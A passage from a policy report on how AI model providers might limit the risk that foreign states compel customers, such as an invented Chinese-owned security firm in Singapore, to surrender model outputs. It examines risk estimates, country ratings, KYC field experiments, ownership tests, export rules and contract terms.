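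### Why severity may be a better guide

Rosenthal's method estimates only the probability of foreign access, because it treats every access as maximally severe. That assumption makes sense for a bank or a tax office, which breaks its duty of secrecy whichever client's file gets out, but much less for a model provider. Firm B's draft marketing emails would be of very little use to a state, but knowledge of a flaw in widely used software may let it break into thousands of organisations.

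The Swiss federal government approached the same Microsoft software differently from Zurich. In *Rechtsgrundlagenanalyse für den Einsatz von Microsoft (M365)*, Unternährer and Aebischer (2025) judge, without calculating a probability, that American access is possible but that the risk is probably manageable, since disclosures are fairly rare and mostly concern metadata, such as who wrote to whom, rather than content. The government's rules also limit what officials may put in the cloud. They generally exclude classified information and especially sensitive personal data, with exceptions where strong encryption protects them. These limits should reduce what could be disclosed if the judgement about American access turns out to be wrong.

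The same approach works for firm A. In another invented example, the firm finds ten serious flaws a month and reports them at once, and its clients take three months to repair each one. Its files would describe about 30 unrepaired flaws at any time if it kept every finding, but only two or three if it deleted each finding a week after reporting it.

| | Keeps findings | Deletes after a week |
|---|---|---|
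| Unrepaired flaws on file | 30 | about 2.5 |
| Expected loss over five years at 17% risk | about 5 | about 0.4 |
| Expected loss over five years at 54% risk | about 16 | about 1.4 |

Assuming one successful demand, the expected loss is the probability of an order multiplied by the number of flaws on file. Even under the worst estimate in the earlier table, deleting findings leaves a smaller expected loss than keeping them does under the middle estimate. A provider can therefore be fairly sure that deletion is worth asking for, even if it can't tell whether the risk is 17% or 54%.

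Deletion doesn't help if officials order firm A to send them each new finding as it appears. Over a year, they would receive about 120 flaws, regardless of what the firm had on file at the start. Blocking firm A's account from searching for unknown flaws would reduce the loss in both cases, but it would also remove most of what firm A wants the model for.

Severity is uncertain too, and a provider might misjudge which flaws are dangerous. But the provider can learn a good deal about severity from the customer's business, the features the customer has requested and how long the customer keeps outputs. The provider can also change some of these factors, whereas it cannot influence how often a foreign government issues orders.

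### Ready-made country ratings

Several kinds of country score exist, and compliance departments already use some of them, but they were designed to measure things other than the chance of an order. A provider may be tempted to use one anyway because that chance is so hard to estimate.

The most familiar country lists cover states with weak controls on financial crime. The best known come from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. These lists identify places where criminals might hide money, which helps in judging whether a customer's declared owners are its real ones. They can be misleading about compulsion, because under the same standards governments should have strong powers to demand records from companies. A country might therefore get off a list partly by making its companies easier to compel.

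Rule-of-law indices, such as the World Justice Project's, come closer. They rate factors such as limits on government power, corruption and the quality of the courts, all of which affect whether a company can resist an improper order. But they average over a whole legal system, including burglary trials and building permits, and don't count intelligence orders. A good score may also call for a higher second figure in the formula, because where courts work well, a company may contest an order more readily but will almost certainly obey once it has lost. Firm B's 70% could easily be too low for an order that a judicial commissioner has approved and a review has upheld.

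Official lists of countries with adequate data protection are a third possibility. Bundeskanzlei's *Rechtlicher Rahmen für die Nutzung von Public-Cloud-Diensten in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a legal guide from the Swiss Federal Chancellery, reports that Switzerland's list includes the EU's members, Britain, Argentina and New Zealand, but not China. Switzerland added the United States in September 2024, but only for organisations certified under a special agreement. These lists take account of government access, but they concern personal data, and a software flaw is not personal data. The Chancellery also tells officials to assess each case even when the country is on the list, and to consider political risks everywhere, including in EU states.

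The law firm DLA Piper sells an assessment that fits the question better than any of these. Its criteria include laws that let authorities obtain private information, access to the courts, the role of regulators, and the ability to appeal. It also accounts for the fact that some of these laws apply only to certain sectors, which a single national score would not show. But its final rating measures the remaining risk to the person the data describes. If a state obtains details of a software flaw from firm A, the people at risk are the software's users, and firm A's files may not mention any of them.

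A provider could use these sources as evidence for particular figures. For example, a rule-of-law index has some bearing on compliance, and a financial-crime list has some bearing on how far to trust ownership records. Averaging the sources into one jurisdiction score would be worse than using none of them, because the score would appear to measure compulsion when it doesn't.

### Two companies with the same country score

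Even a good jurisdiction score would treat every company in a country alike. Firm A would get either Singapore's score, which ignores its Chinese parent, or China's, which ignores its staff and servers in Singapore. A score based on the place of incorporation also gives risky companies a reason to incorporate elsewhere. The country's score should therefore be only a starting point, to be raised or lowered based on facts about the company.

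| Fact about the customer | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Sector | Chance of an order and severity: a code-security company has more that an intelligence service wants than a hotel chain does |
| State shareholding | Chance of an order and of compliance: officials can ask as owners, without using any legal power |
| Staff in the country, or with family there | Chance of compliance, especially if they can open outputs |
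| Location of data and of remote access | Whether a demand can reach the outputs at all |
| Time for which it keeps outputs | Severity |

As with the EU's criteria for 5G suppliers, each fact should count only once, even if it fits under several headings.

The Swiss Chancellery asks for similar facts about cloud suppliers. It wants contracts to disclose where the service and its technical support operate, and who can access the data from where. It considers processing in an unknown location unacceptable. A model provider could ask a customer for the same information.

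Such facts can change the risk greatly, as two more invented companies in Singapore illustrate. A Chinese investor owns 10% of the first, and all its staff and data are in Singapore. If the yearly chance of an order is 1%, the chance of compliance is 40%, and the chance that the provider doesn't learn in time is 80%, its five-year risk is about 1.6%. A Chinese state fund owns 30% of the second, and its engineers in Shanghai can open every finding. If the same three chances are 10%, 95% and 90%, its five-year risk is about 36%.

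Both customers would get the same score for Singapore. Anthropic's 50% ownership rule would also allow both if nobody else from the places it covers held shares. To tell them apart, a provider would have to find out who the 30% shareholder is and what the engineers in Shanghai can access.

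## What identity and ownership checks can detect

KYC checks are meant to uncover facts like these about a customer. Banks and company-formation firms have had to make such checks for decades, and researchers have posed as customers to test how well they do it.

### Posing as buyers of shell companies

A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Financial Action Task Force standards require governments to be able to find out who ultimately controls such a company. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up and sell shell companies ask each buyer for proof of identity. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether they do.

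The three political scientists invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which documents the buyer would need. They assigned the buyer's profile at random, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from the profile. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

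Of the sellers who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no documents at all. One answered the terrorism email by offering to form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

The next table gives the results outside the main American sample. The last four columns show shares of the replies, calculated from the study's counts.

| Buyer's profile | Emails sent | No reply | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID | Refused |
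|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 33% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 37% | 26% | 13% | 24% |

The corruption profile mainly affected whether sellers replied. Those who did reply asked the man from Uzbekistan for certified documents about as often as they asked the man from Norway. Findley and colleagues report that the profile made sellers less likely to demand certified identification. The share of all emails that led to such a demand did fall, from 19% to 15%, but mostly because fewer sellers replied. The rules require sellers to be stricter with buyers who look corrupt. These sellers were not stricter, though they were not clearly laxer either.

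To test whether silence was a polite refusal, the researchers wrote again to the sellers who had not answered, asking only whether they were still in business. About nine in ten ignored that email too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorism profile went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk one, and because the researchers assigned profiles at random, some sellers must have been avoiding the buyer.

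Telling sellers about the international rule made no difference, but when emails to American sellers mentioned the US tax authority, the share that drew an offer that required no documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Sellers apparently pay more attention to an agency that can punish them than to a standard.

A buyer would have had to write to about 25 sellers in tax havens before one offered a shell company without asking for identification, but to only about eight in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) found a similar pattern in a companion study of 1,639 firms. Just 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample met the full standard, whereas several countries that regulate these sellers had nearly perfect records. A country's good reputation was therefore weak evidence that its firms checked carefully.

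### A second round, and a test of banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. Requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% of all emails to 5.6%, and offers without any identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. The second round used a different and larger pool of sellers, so the decline may not be real, but the figures show no clear improvement.

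Public registers of company owners were the main reform of the intervening decade, but Findley and colleagues point out that they often relied on whatever owners declared. The British register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain has since started to verify the identity of directors and controlling owners, which should remove such entries but will not reveal when a real person holds shares on someone else's behalf.

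Banks are larger than company sellers and face much heavier fines. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they formed 12 companies in places with different reputations, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. They then approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, varying the companies' stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million.

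The banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies, and larger revenues did not make them noticeably more willing to take a company on. Signs of terrorist financing were the exception and led to more refusals and more unanswered inquiries. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow "organizational scripts", fixed routines that staff apply to every applicant. Staff can follow such a routine correctly without asking whether a particular customer needs a closer look.

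About a third of the replies requesting more documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers from any representative of the company would have been enough. A bank could then verify an employee's passport and record a successful check without knowing who owned its customer.

### How far the results apply to AI providers

A frontier AI provider is a large company with compliance staff and few competitors, while a seller of shell companies may be one person with a website. Providers also have a motive that these sellers lack, because a customer that copies a model damages the provider's business. But banks also had compliance staff and strong motives, and most of them still treated all applicants alike.

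The experiments are also relevant to honest customers. The consultant from Uzbekistan was fictitious, but he told sellers where he lived and what he did. Most sellers who replied knew the relevant fact and carried on as usual. Firm A would be equally open about its Chinese parent, so the main danger is that a provider records the parent's name and then does nothing with it.

The percentages do not apply directly to AI providers. The study covered only the first exchange of emails, and some sellers might have asked for documents later. An AI provider can also monitor how a customer uses its account for as long as the account is open, whereas a seller of shell companies may never hear from the buyer again.

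A provider could measure its own rates by running the same experiment on its sales staff or resellers. It would submit applications that differ only in the owner and count how often each kind leads to further questions. With about 100 applications of each kind, it could usually detect an increase from 50% to 70%. Detecting a smaller difference would take a larger test, but if staff question Chinese-owned and British-owned applicants at nearly the same rate, they are probably following a checklist rather than assessing risk.

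### What AI providers check now

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check for individual users. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects the images, and the process usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic asks for the check in "a few use cases", such as when a user tries to access certain capabilities or as part of a routine integrity check.

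This check should make it harder to run fraudulent accounts in bulk. Wherever it applied, a proxy network like the one Anthropic found would need a new face and a new document to replace each banned account. Firm A, however, has no fraudulent accounts. Its Singaporean engineer would pass with a genuine passport, and Anthropic would learn nothing about the 60% shareholder. The check also does not establish where the engineer works, since Anthropic does not accept employee badges as identification.

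Anthropic cannot enforce its ownership rule with the photo check, so it needs another source of information, such as a company register or the customer's own declaration.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a similar check for organisations that use its API, in which someone presents a government-issued identity document on the organisation's behalf. A valid document proves that the person exists, but not who controls the organisation. The replies from banks that would have accepted any representative's papers show the same weakness.

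Vetting for sensitive work looks more closely at what a customer does. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, relaxes some restrictions on security work for verified users and companies. It has to distinguish people who repair software from people who attack it, and firm A repairs software. Firm A has real clients, a record of reporting flaws and a good reason to want a model that finds more of them. It would be an excellent candidate on every criterion except who could make it hand over the results. This kind of vetting needs an ownership check more than ordinary sign-up does, because it unlocks the features whose outputs a state would most like to have.

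### Checks on cloud customers

Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI have mostly concerned computing power, not models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies identify any customer who buys enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would exempt ordinary customers, since very few people need that much computing power.

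In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers, including the beneficial owners of corporate customers, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until April 2024 and had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

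American chip export policy has since adopted parts of the idea. A licensing policy published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving chips bound for China to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The company making the check may therefore be in China, where the government could compel it.

The newest measure, an interim final rule on remote access from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to export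 rules. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping chips.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

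The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. An operator would find it hard to apply the rule without finding out where each large customer's parent has its headquarters, although the rule doesn't use the term KYC.

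BIS controls chips and the data centres that use them, not model APIs, and an ordinary API account uses far fewer than 760 chips. Firm A could send a model a few thousand files, receive descriptions of serious flaws and remain far below the threshold. Computing power is a reasonable measure of whether somebody could train a large model, but a poor measure of how much harm a government could do with a model's answers.

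In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not on answers from a hosted model. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally removed those controls. A provider that wants to keep a frontier model's outputs away from companies like firm A therefore has to rely largely on its own rules, though they can use the same parent-headquarters test.

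### Firm A under five ownership tests

To compare the tests, suppose that a Chinese parent owns 60% of firm A, Singaporean managers own the other 40%, and a founder in Shanghai owns 40% of the parent. Two variations are harder to judge. In one, the parent sells some shares and keeps 49%. In the other, there is no parent, and the founder directly holds 10% of firm A in special shares that carry most of the votes.

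| Test | Parent holds 60% | Parent holds 49% | Founder holds 10% and most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% owned from a restricted country, directly or indirectly (Anthropic) | Catches firm A | Misses it | Misses it |
| An individual with at least 25%, or one in control (US banking) | Misses the founder's 24% stake | Misses the founder's 19.6% stake | May identify the founder as the person in control |
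| Headquarters of the ultimate parent (Commerce, November 2026) | Catches firm A | Depends on whether a 49% holder counts as a parent | Misses it if its headquarters are in Singapore |
| Name on a government list (Commerce) | Only if the list names firm A | Only if the list names firm A | Only if the list names firm A |
| "Covered person" (Justice Department) | Catches firm A | Misses it unless the department names it | Covers the founder but not the firm, unless the department names it |

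The banking test has the lowest threshold, 25%, but still performs badly on firm A as it stands. The test is designed to identify the people behind the money. The founder owns 40% of the parent company, which owns 60% of firm A, so the founder's indirect stake is 24%, just below the threshold. American banks must also identify one person with significant control over the customer, but firm A could truthfully name its Singaporean chief executive. For compulsion risk, the fact that the parent is a Chinese company matters more than the wealth of any one shareholder. A provider that borrowed the 25% threshold should apply it to companies as well as people, which would catch the parent whether it owned 60% or 49% of firm A.

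The term "covered person" comes from the Justice Department's rules on bulk sensitive data about Americans, in force since April 2025. It includes companies organised or based in China or any of five other countries, and foreign companies at least 50% owned by such companies, directly or indirectly. It also includes foreign individuals who live mainly in those countries or work for a covered company. Since firm A is covered, its foreign staff are too, even if they have never been to China.

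The definition is useful to a model provider because it includes individuals as well as firms. If firm B opened an office in Shanghai, the ownership tests would detect nothing, since the firm has British owners and a British headquarters. But the engineers who live in Shanghai would be covered persons. A provider could apply the same idea to access by allowing firm B to use the model but blocking those engineers' accounts.

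Small differences in wording also matter. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned passes Anthropic's test, which covers companies more than 50% Chinese-owned, but fails the Justice Department's, which covers those at 50% or more. The result can also depend on how a test counts indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a customer, multiplying the stakes gives 36%, and the customer passes. Under the method that the US Treasury uses for sanctions, the holding company is treated as restricted because the Chinese company owns more than half of it, so its full 60% stake counts and the customer fails. The Treasury's method is better suited to judging compulsion because whoever controls the holding company controls all of its votes in the customer.

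Commerce briefly combined its list with an ownership test. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, individually or combined, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If firm A's parent had been on the list, firm A would have faced the same restrictions without being named. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China. The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 (BIS, 2025), but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027.

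The rule is therefore not in force, and the law firm Fenwick notes that during the suspension Commerce's restrictions apply only to the companies and addresses on its lists. Firm A's legal position changed twice in six weeks, although its owner, its staff and China's intelligence law stayed the same. A provider that tied its test to the government's would have refused firm A in October 2025 and accepted it in December because of a tariff negotiation.

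All five tests can miss a later sale. Even if firm A had been wholly Singaporean when the provider checked it, a Chinese company could have bought it the next day. If sales happen at random times, a provider that checks once a year will take six months on average to discover one, and a provider that checks monthly will take about two weeks. Frequent checks take little work when a company register reports changes promptly. They are much less useful for detecting private agreements, such as an option to buy shares later or a promise to vote as someone else directs, which may not appear in any register.

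A company can also avoid being flagged by the parent test by moving its headquarters. Manus would have passed on paper even before its sale to Meta, because its parent was a Singapore company.

### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose a provider checks firm A perfectly and knows every shareholder, where each director lives and which engineers can open the outputs. It then knows which governments' laws may reach the firm and by what route. Legal reach is the first condition for harm. The provider still doesn't know whether a government will issue an order, whether firm A would comply or whether anyone would find out.

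Company records are more informative about standing duties than about specific orders. The 48-hour rule, for example, is a standing duty that applies to the parent if it makes network software in China. For a specific order, the records show only that there is someone officials could send it to.

A check can also reduce the later uncertainties a little, for example by revealing a state shareholder. But whether directors could refuse an order depends partly on their family ties. An ordinary KYC form does not cover relatives, and there are good reasons not to collect that information.

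### Privacy and the exclusion of honest customers

Identity checks meant to guard against compelled customers create a new collection of passport and face images, which a court or government could compel the provider to hand over. Under Anthropic's terms, Persona stores the images, may use them only to verify identity and improve its fraud prevention, and must delete them within set limits. Anthropic can view the records but does not copy them to its own systems. It says it may have to share identity data in response to valid legal process.

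Those records can also make new restrictions possible. If Anthropic had held a verified nationality for every user in June 2026, it could more easily have obeyed the US order by cutting off only foreign nationals, instead of disabling two models for everyone. People would disagree about whether that outcome was better. Ownership checks on companies are less intrusive, since much of the information is already public, and they reveal more about the risk of compulsion.

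The greater harm is to customers who would never have received an order. If each of 100 companies like firm A has a 5% chance of receiving one in any year, about 77 will have received none after five years. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the number is about 98, and at 20% it is about 33. Since nobody knows which yearly chance is right, a provider that refuses all 100 cannot know whether it has turned away mostly harmless customers or mostly dangerous ones.

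Lowering the ownership threshold from 50% to 25% would catch a parent company that keeps a 49% stake. It would also catch companies whose Chinese investor has no board seat, no access to outputs and no way to outvote the other owners. These companies can sometimes resolve the concern by buying out the investor, but a buyout can't resolve concerns about an employee's nationality or family ties.

The experiments suggest how such a policy would work in a busy sales department. ICIJ reports that banks tended to accept or reject a company outright when they saw signs of terrorist financing or a demand for secrecy, instead of asking more questions. Company sellers ignored the consultant who worked for Muslim charities more often than the one from Norway, and an honest man with that job could not have answered a concern that nobody raised with him. A clerk can refuse a customer in a few seconds,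 while a proper inquiry into firm A might take days and require someone who can read a Chinese share register.

A provider can make that inquiry if it does so for only a few customers. Firm B's customers draft marketing emails, so checking who owns them would mostly collect personal data for no benefit. An investigator would do better to use the week checking a company that asks for help finding unknown software flaws. If the investigator finds that the company has a Chinese parent, then before the provider decides, it should give the company a chance to show that the parent's staff cannot open the results.

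## What contract terms can and cannot secure

Suppose firm A shows a provider that staff at firm A's parent company cannot open the model's findings. The parent could give them access a month later unless firm A has promised to keep the findings separate from the parent. Such a promise belongs in firm A's contract with the provider. But most clauses in providers' existing contracts deal with customers who choose to misuse a model, and few would help if a state forced firm A to hand something over.

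### What the standard terms cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers use the models only in supported regions. Customers may not resell access or train competing models without approval, and they must answer reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had similar limits and also forbade customers to transfer API keys. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 1 January 2026. Microsoft forbids customers to resell its Azure cloud services. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allow access only from an available region, and Google kept this rule in a later version. A company in Singapore can meet it regardless of who owns the company.

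An honest customer can keep nearly all of these promises and still give its archive of findings to a government, because doing so is not resale and doesn't involve using the model.

A few clauses do bear on compulsion. Anthropic's ownership rule bars firm A from buying access in the first place. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban use for intelligence purposes without the company's review and approval. If Chinese officials gave firm A's staff a list of tasks to run, the firm would break that rule even though it had no choice, and OpenAI could cut off its access after finding out. The same policies now also prohibit taking outputs from ordinary use and later supplying them to train a rival model. Giving firm A's archive to a Chinese AI laboratory for that purpose would be a breach, but officials who demand an archive need not say why they want it.

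One provision could even make it easier for a parent company to use a customer's account. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let affiliates use the account, including any company that controls the customer. Firm A's parent could have used the account openly, as long as its staff connected from a supported country. The current version, as ConductAtlas quotes it, makes the customer liable for its affiliates' use of the service. That gives firm A a reason to keep its parent out, but doesn't require firm A to do so.

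None of these terms lets a provider inspect a customer's own disks. Google Cloud may review a customer's applications and data when investigating a possible violation, but this mainly helps with material in Google's cloud. Anthropic may ask questions to support its usage policy, but a government's demand for old findings doesn't concern how the customer uses the model.

It is also less certain that the terms still apply once the provider ends access, which is when retained material matters most. OpenAI's 2025 agreement did not list its ban on using outputs to train competing models among the clauses that survive termination. Anthropic's list also omits its use restrictions, although it includes any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose". A provider that wants firm A to protect old outputs after the account closes should say so expressly.

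### How quickly a provider may act

Google Cloud's terms allow immediate suspension if Google suspects unauthorised access by a third party. For an ordinary policy violation, the customer has 24 hours to correct the problem. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed suspension without notice where necessary to stop a use that posed a credible risk of harm. Both would probably cover officials using firm A's key, though an official with a valid order might dispute that the access was "unauthorised".

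Anthropic may suspend a customer if the customer breaks its rules or endangers the service, or if the law prohibits the sale. Otherwise it must give 30 days' notice before ending access. If firm A's Chinese owner held 49%, the firm would pass the ownership rule. If it then honestly reported that it had been forced to surrender its files, it would have broken no obvious rule. Unless Anthropic could argue that the demand for the files endangered the service, firm A would keep its access for another month. At ten serious flaws a month, it would find about ten more that the state could demand.

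### Notice clauses that protect the customer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have terms that let a company disclose the other side's confidential information when the law requires it, but the company must try to warn the other side. Under Anthropic's terms, outputs belong to the customer and count as the customer's confidential information, as they did under OpenAI's 2025 agreement. Anthropic must therefore try to warn firm A if a government demands firm A's outputs from Anthropic, but firm A has no matching duty to warn Anthropic if a government demands the same outputs from firm A.

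The same is true of deletion. Firm A can ask Anthropic to destroy firm A's confidential information, but Anthropic can't use that clause to make firm A destroy its findings. This suits most customers, who want to own what they pay for and keep it private, but it wasn't written to address a provider's concerns about its customer's government.

A provider could add a clause for firm A that reverses the duty to give notice, but the wording of the exceptions would matter. Anthropic's terms excuse a company from giving notice only "where expressly prohibited". Google's terms also excuse a company that decides notice could obstruct a government investigation, even if nobody has imposed a gag rule. A nervous director at firm A could use Google's exception for almost any official request. Google Cloud's change log, which runs to July 2026, records no later revision of that exception.

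### Why a contract gives way to an order

A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. China's government is not a party to firm A's contract, so the provider has no claim against the government. The provider can only end the contract or bring a claim against firm A, usually after the state has obtained what it wanted.

The provider's claim for damages is weak. Anthropic's terms limit most damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. If firm A spends $100,000 a year on the model, it would owe at most about that much, even if the leaked flaw affected millions of computers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also excused failures caused by events beyond a party's control, such as "governmental action". A formal government order might therefore excuse the breach the provider was worried about. A telephone call from the parent company would be a weaker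 excuse, because a shareholder's wishes are not government action.

Larger penalties would do little to change this. A manager who has to choose between a breach-of-contract claim and detention will probably obey the state, and a heavy penalty gives the firm another reason to keep quiet about having done so.

State orders have already affected contracts in two of the cases described earlier. Anthropic's present terms let it suspend service without liability when the law prohibits that service, as the US order of June 2026 did for foreign nationals using two Claude models. Meta's contract to buy Manus did not stop China from undoing the sale.

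Only a government can promise how it will use its powers. A provider could ask its own government to seek such a promise from another state, but doing this for each customer would be impractical. A later government might also break the promise. Official assurances may also be judged inadequate, as those behind Privacy Shield were in Schrems II.

### Europe's clauses on foreign orders

The European Commission's standard contractual clauses of 2021 take this limit as their starting point. They tell the company that receives European data what to do before and after a foreign state makes a demand. Firm A would be in the position of that company. Clauses 14 and 15 contain most of the duties, and clause 16 adds detail on ending the contract:

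1. Both companies warrant that they have no reason to believe that local law or practice will stop the recipient from keeping its promises. The recipient must report any later change.
2. If an authority makes a legally binding request, the recipient promptly tells the sender what the authority asked for, on what legal basis, and how it replied. If a gag rule forbids this, the recipient must use its best efforts to have the ban lifted, and keep a record of those efforts.
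3. The recipient reviews whether the request is lawful and challenges it if there are reasonable grounds to think it isn't. It also asks the court to suspend the request in the meantime.
4. If it has to comply, it discloses the minimum that a reasonable reading of the request allows.
5. If the recipient can no longer keep its promises, it tells the sender, which suspends the transfer and may end the contract.

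Like gag rules, blocking laws are an obstacle to these duties, because they penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from carrying out discriminatory measures that foreign countries take against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the injured party sue. The EU has had a blocking statute against certain American sanctions since 1996.

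| Duty | If a gag rule applies | If a blocking law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about local law | Unaffected when first given; a secret order could prevent an update | Little conflict, since describing a law is not obeying a foreign one |
| Notice of a request | Fails until the ban ends | Little conflict in most cases |
| Challenge | Still possible, but the provider may not know about it | Riskier if the company's argument relies on a foreign restriction |
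| Minimum disclosure | Still possible, but nobody outside can check it | Conflict if the company withholds data because foreign law says so |
| Suspension and termination | Works only if the provider learns that something is wrong | A provider abroad can still act; the customer may risk a claim for cooperating |

It is unclear whether a blocking law would treat a private company's own policy as a foreign country's measure, but careful drafting can reduce that risk. Excluding firm A's parent because American policy is hostile to China makes it easier to argue that the term is a foreign measure, while a term that keeps findings from all shareholders, wherever they are from, looks like ordinary confidentiality. By contrast, Anthropic's general ban on providing access where American law prohibits it openly depends on foreign law.

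The warranty is probably the most useful of the five duties for a model provider, because the customer gives it before receiving any order it might have to hide. It also covers standing duties, which the notice clause largely misses because they apply without a request from an authority. A parent company subject to China's 48-hour rule could not honestly warrant that no local law requires it to disclose findings, and the provider would learn this before the sale. Microsoft gets the same information from its MAPP partners by asking them to declare any duty to report flaws.

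The usefulness of a duty to challenge state requests depends on the courts and the law. The duty would be more useful in a contract with firm B than in one with a company under Chinese intelligence law, which allows such broad requests that a lawyer may find no grounds for calling one unlawful. The clauses also do not require a company to resist a request it considers lawful but harmful.

### Chains of intermediaries

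Often the provider has no contract with the company using its model. It may sell to a cloud platform, which sells to a reseller, which sells to firm A. Each contract binds only the two companies that signed it, so a promise to give notice or delete findings reaches firm A only if every company in between repeats it in its own contract.

Providers try to pass their rules on to downstream customers. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud limited use to the regions Anthropic itself supported. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, reports that since June 2026 Microsoft has applied its AI code of conduct to every model on its Foundry platform, including other companies' models. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* make Databricks' customers responsible for implementing the required safeguards.

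A developer's restrictions can also fail to cover everyone who uses its model. Microsoft passes on Meta's rule barring companies based mainly in the European Union from certain Llama models, but the rule exempts the end users of a customer's product. Microsoft also lets some approved customers modify the abuse monitoring on models it sells, so a customer that buys through Azure may face less scrutiny than under the usual settings.

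A warning from firm A has to travel back up the same chain to the provider. If firm A, the reseller and the cloud platform each have a 90% chance of passing it on in time, the chance that it reaches the provider in time is 0.9³, or about 73%. Any of these companies may also be under a gag rule of its own.

Each company that stores prompts and outputs creates another archive, and a state needs power over only one of these companies to obtain a copy. If four companies hold copies and each faces an independent 1% chance of an order in a year, the chance that at least one receives an order is about 3.9%. Firm A's promise to delete its findings does not cover the reseller's copy.

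On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a rule, effective 20 November, that requires any intermediary whose service gives third parties direct access to its models to get OpenAI's review and approval first. An application does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its features. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that the rule covers AI gateways and model routers, which send each request to one of several models. Approved companies must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and align enforcement across their own services.

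Firm B would not need approval for a product that uses the model to edit documents. Firm A would not need it either, as long as its clients receive reports. If firm A let clients ask the model anything directly, it would probably become an intermediary. Databricks' page has a similar rule for chat applications, which must keep to a topic and not let users ask the model unrestricted questions.

The rule is helpful because it should let OpenAI learn who runs each gateway. But the published conditions concern misuse, and none covers a government's power over the gateway. A gateway in Singapore with a Chinese parent company could hold the prompts of thousands of companies, so it would be a more attractive target than firm A. OpenAI could use the approval process to ask about ownership, storage and reporting duties.

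OpenAI also asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, which lets it block one person without cutting off the whole organisation. The identifier helps OpenAI trace misconduct through an intermediary, but it doesn't show which state could compel the user.

### Six terms for firm A

A provider that decided to supply firm A could ask for terms beyond its standard contract. It can assess each term by asking what the term would achieve if firm A were honest but had received a secret order that it could not disclose.

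| What firm A would promise | What this achieves if firm A is gagged |
|---|---|
| "We will delete each finding, including backups, a week after reporting it to the client." | Findings already deleted are out of the state's reach. An order could stop further deletion. |
| "No shareholder's staff may open findings, and nobody may open them from outside Singapore." | The state cannot simply ask an engineer in Shanghai. It has to make firm A change its systems or send the files. |
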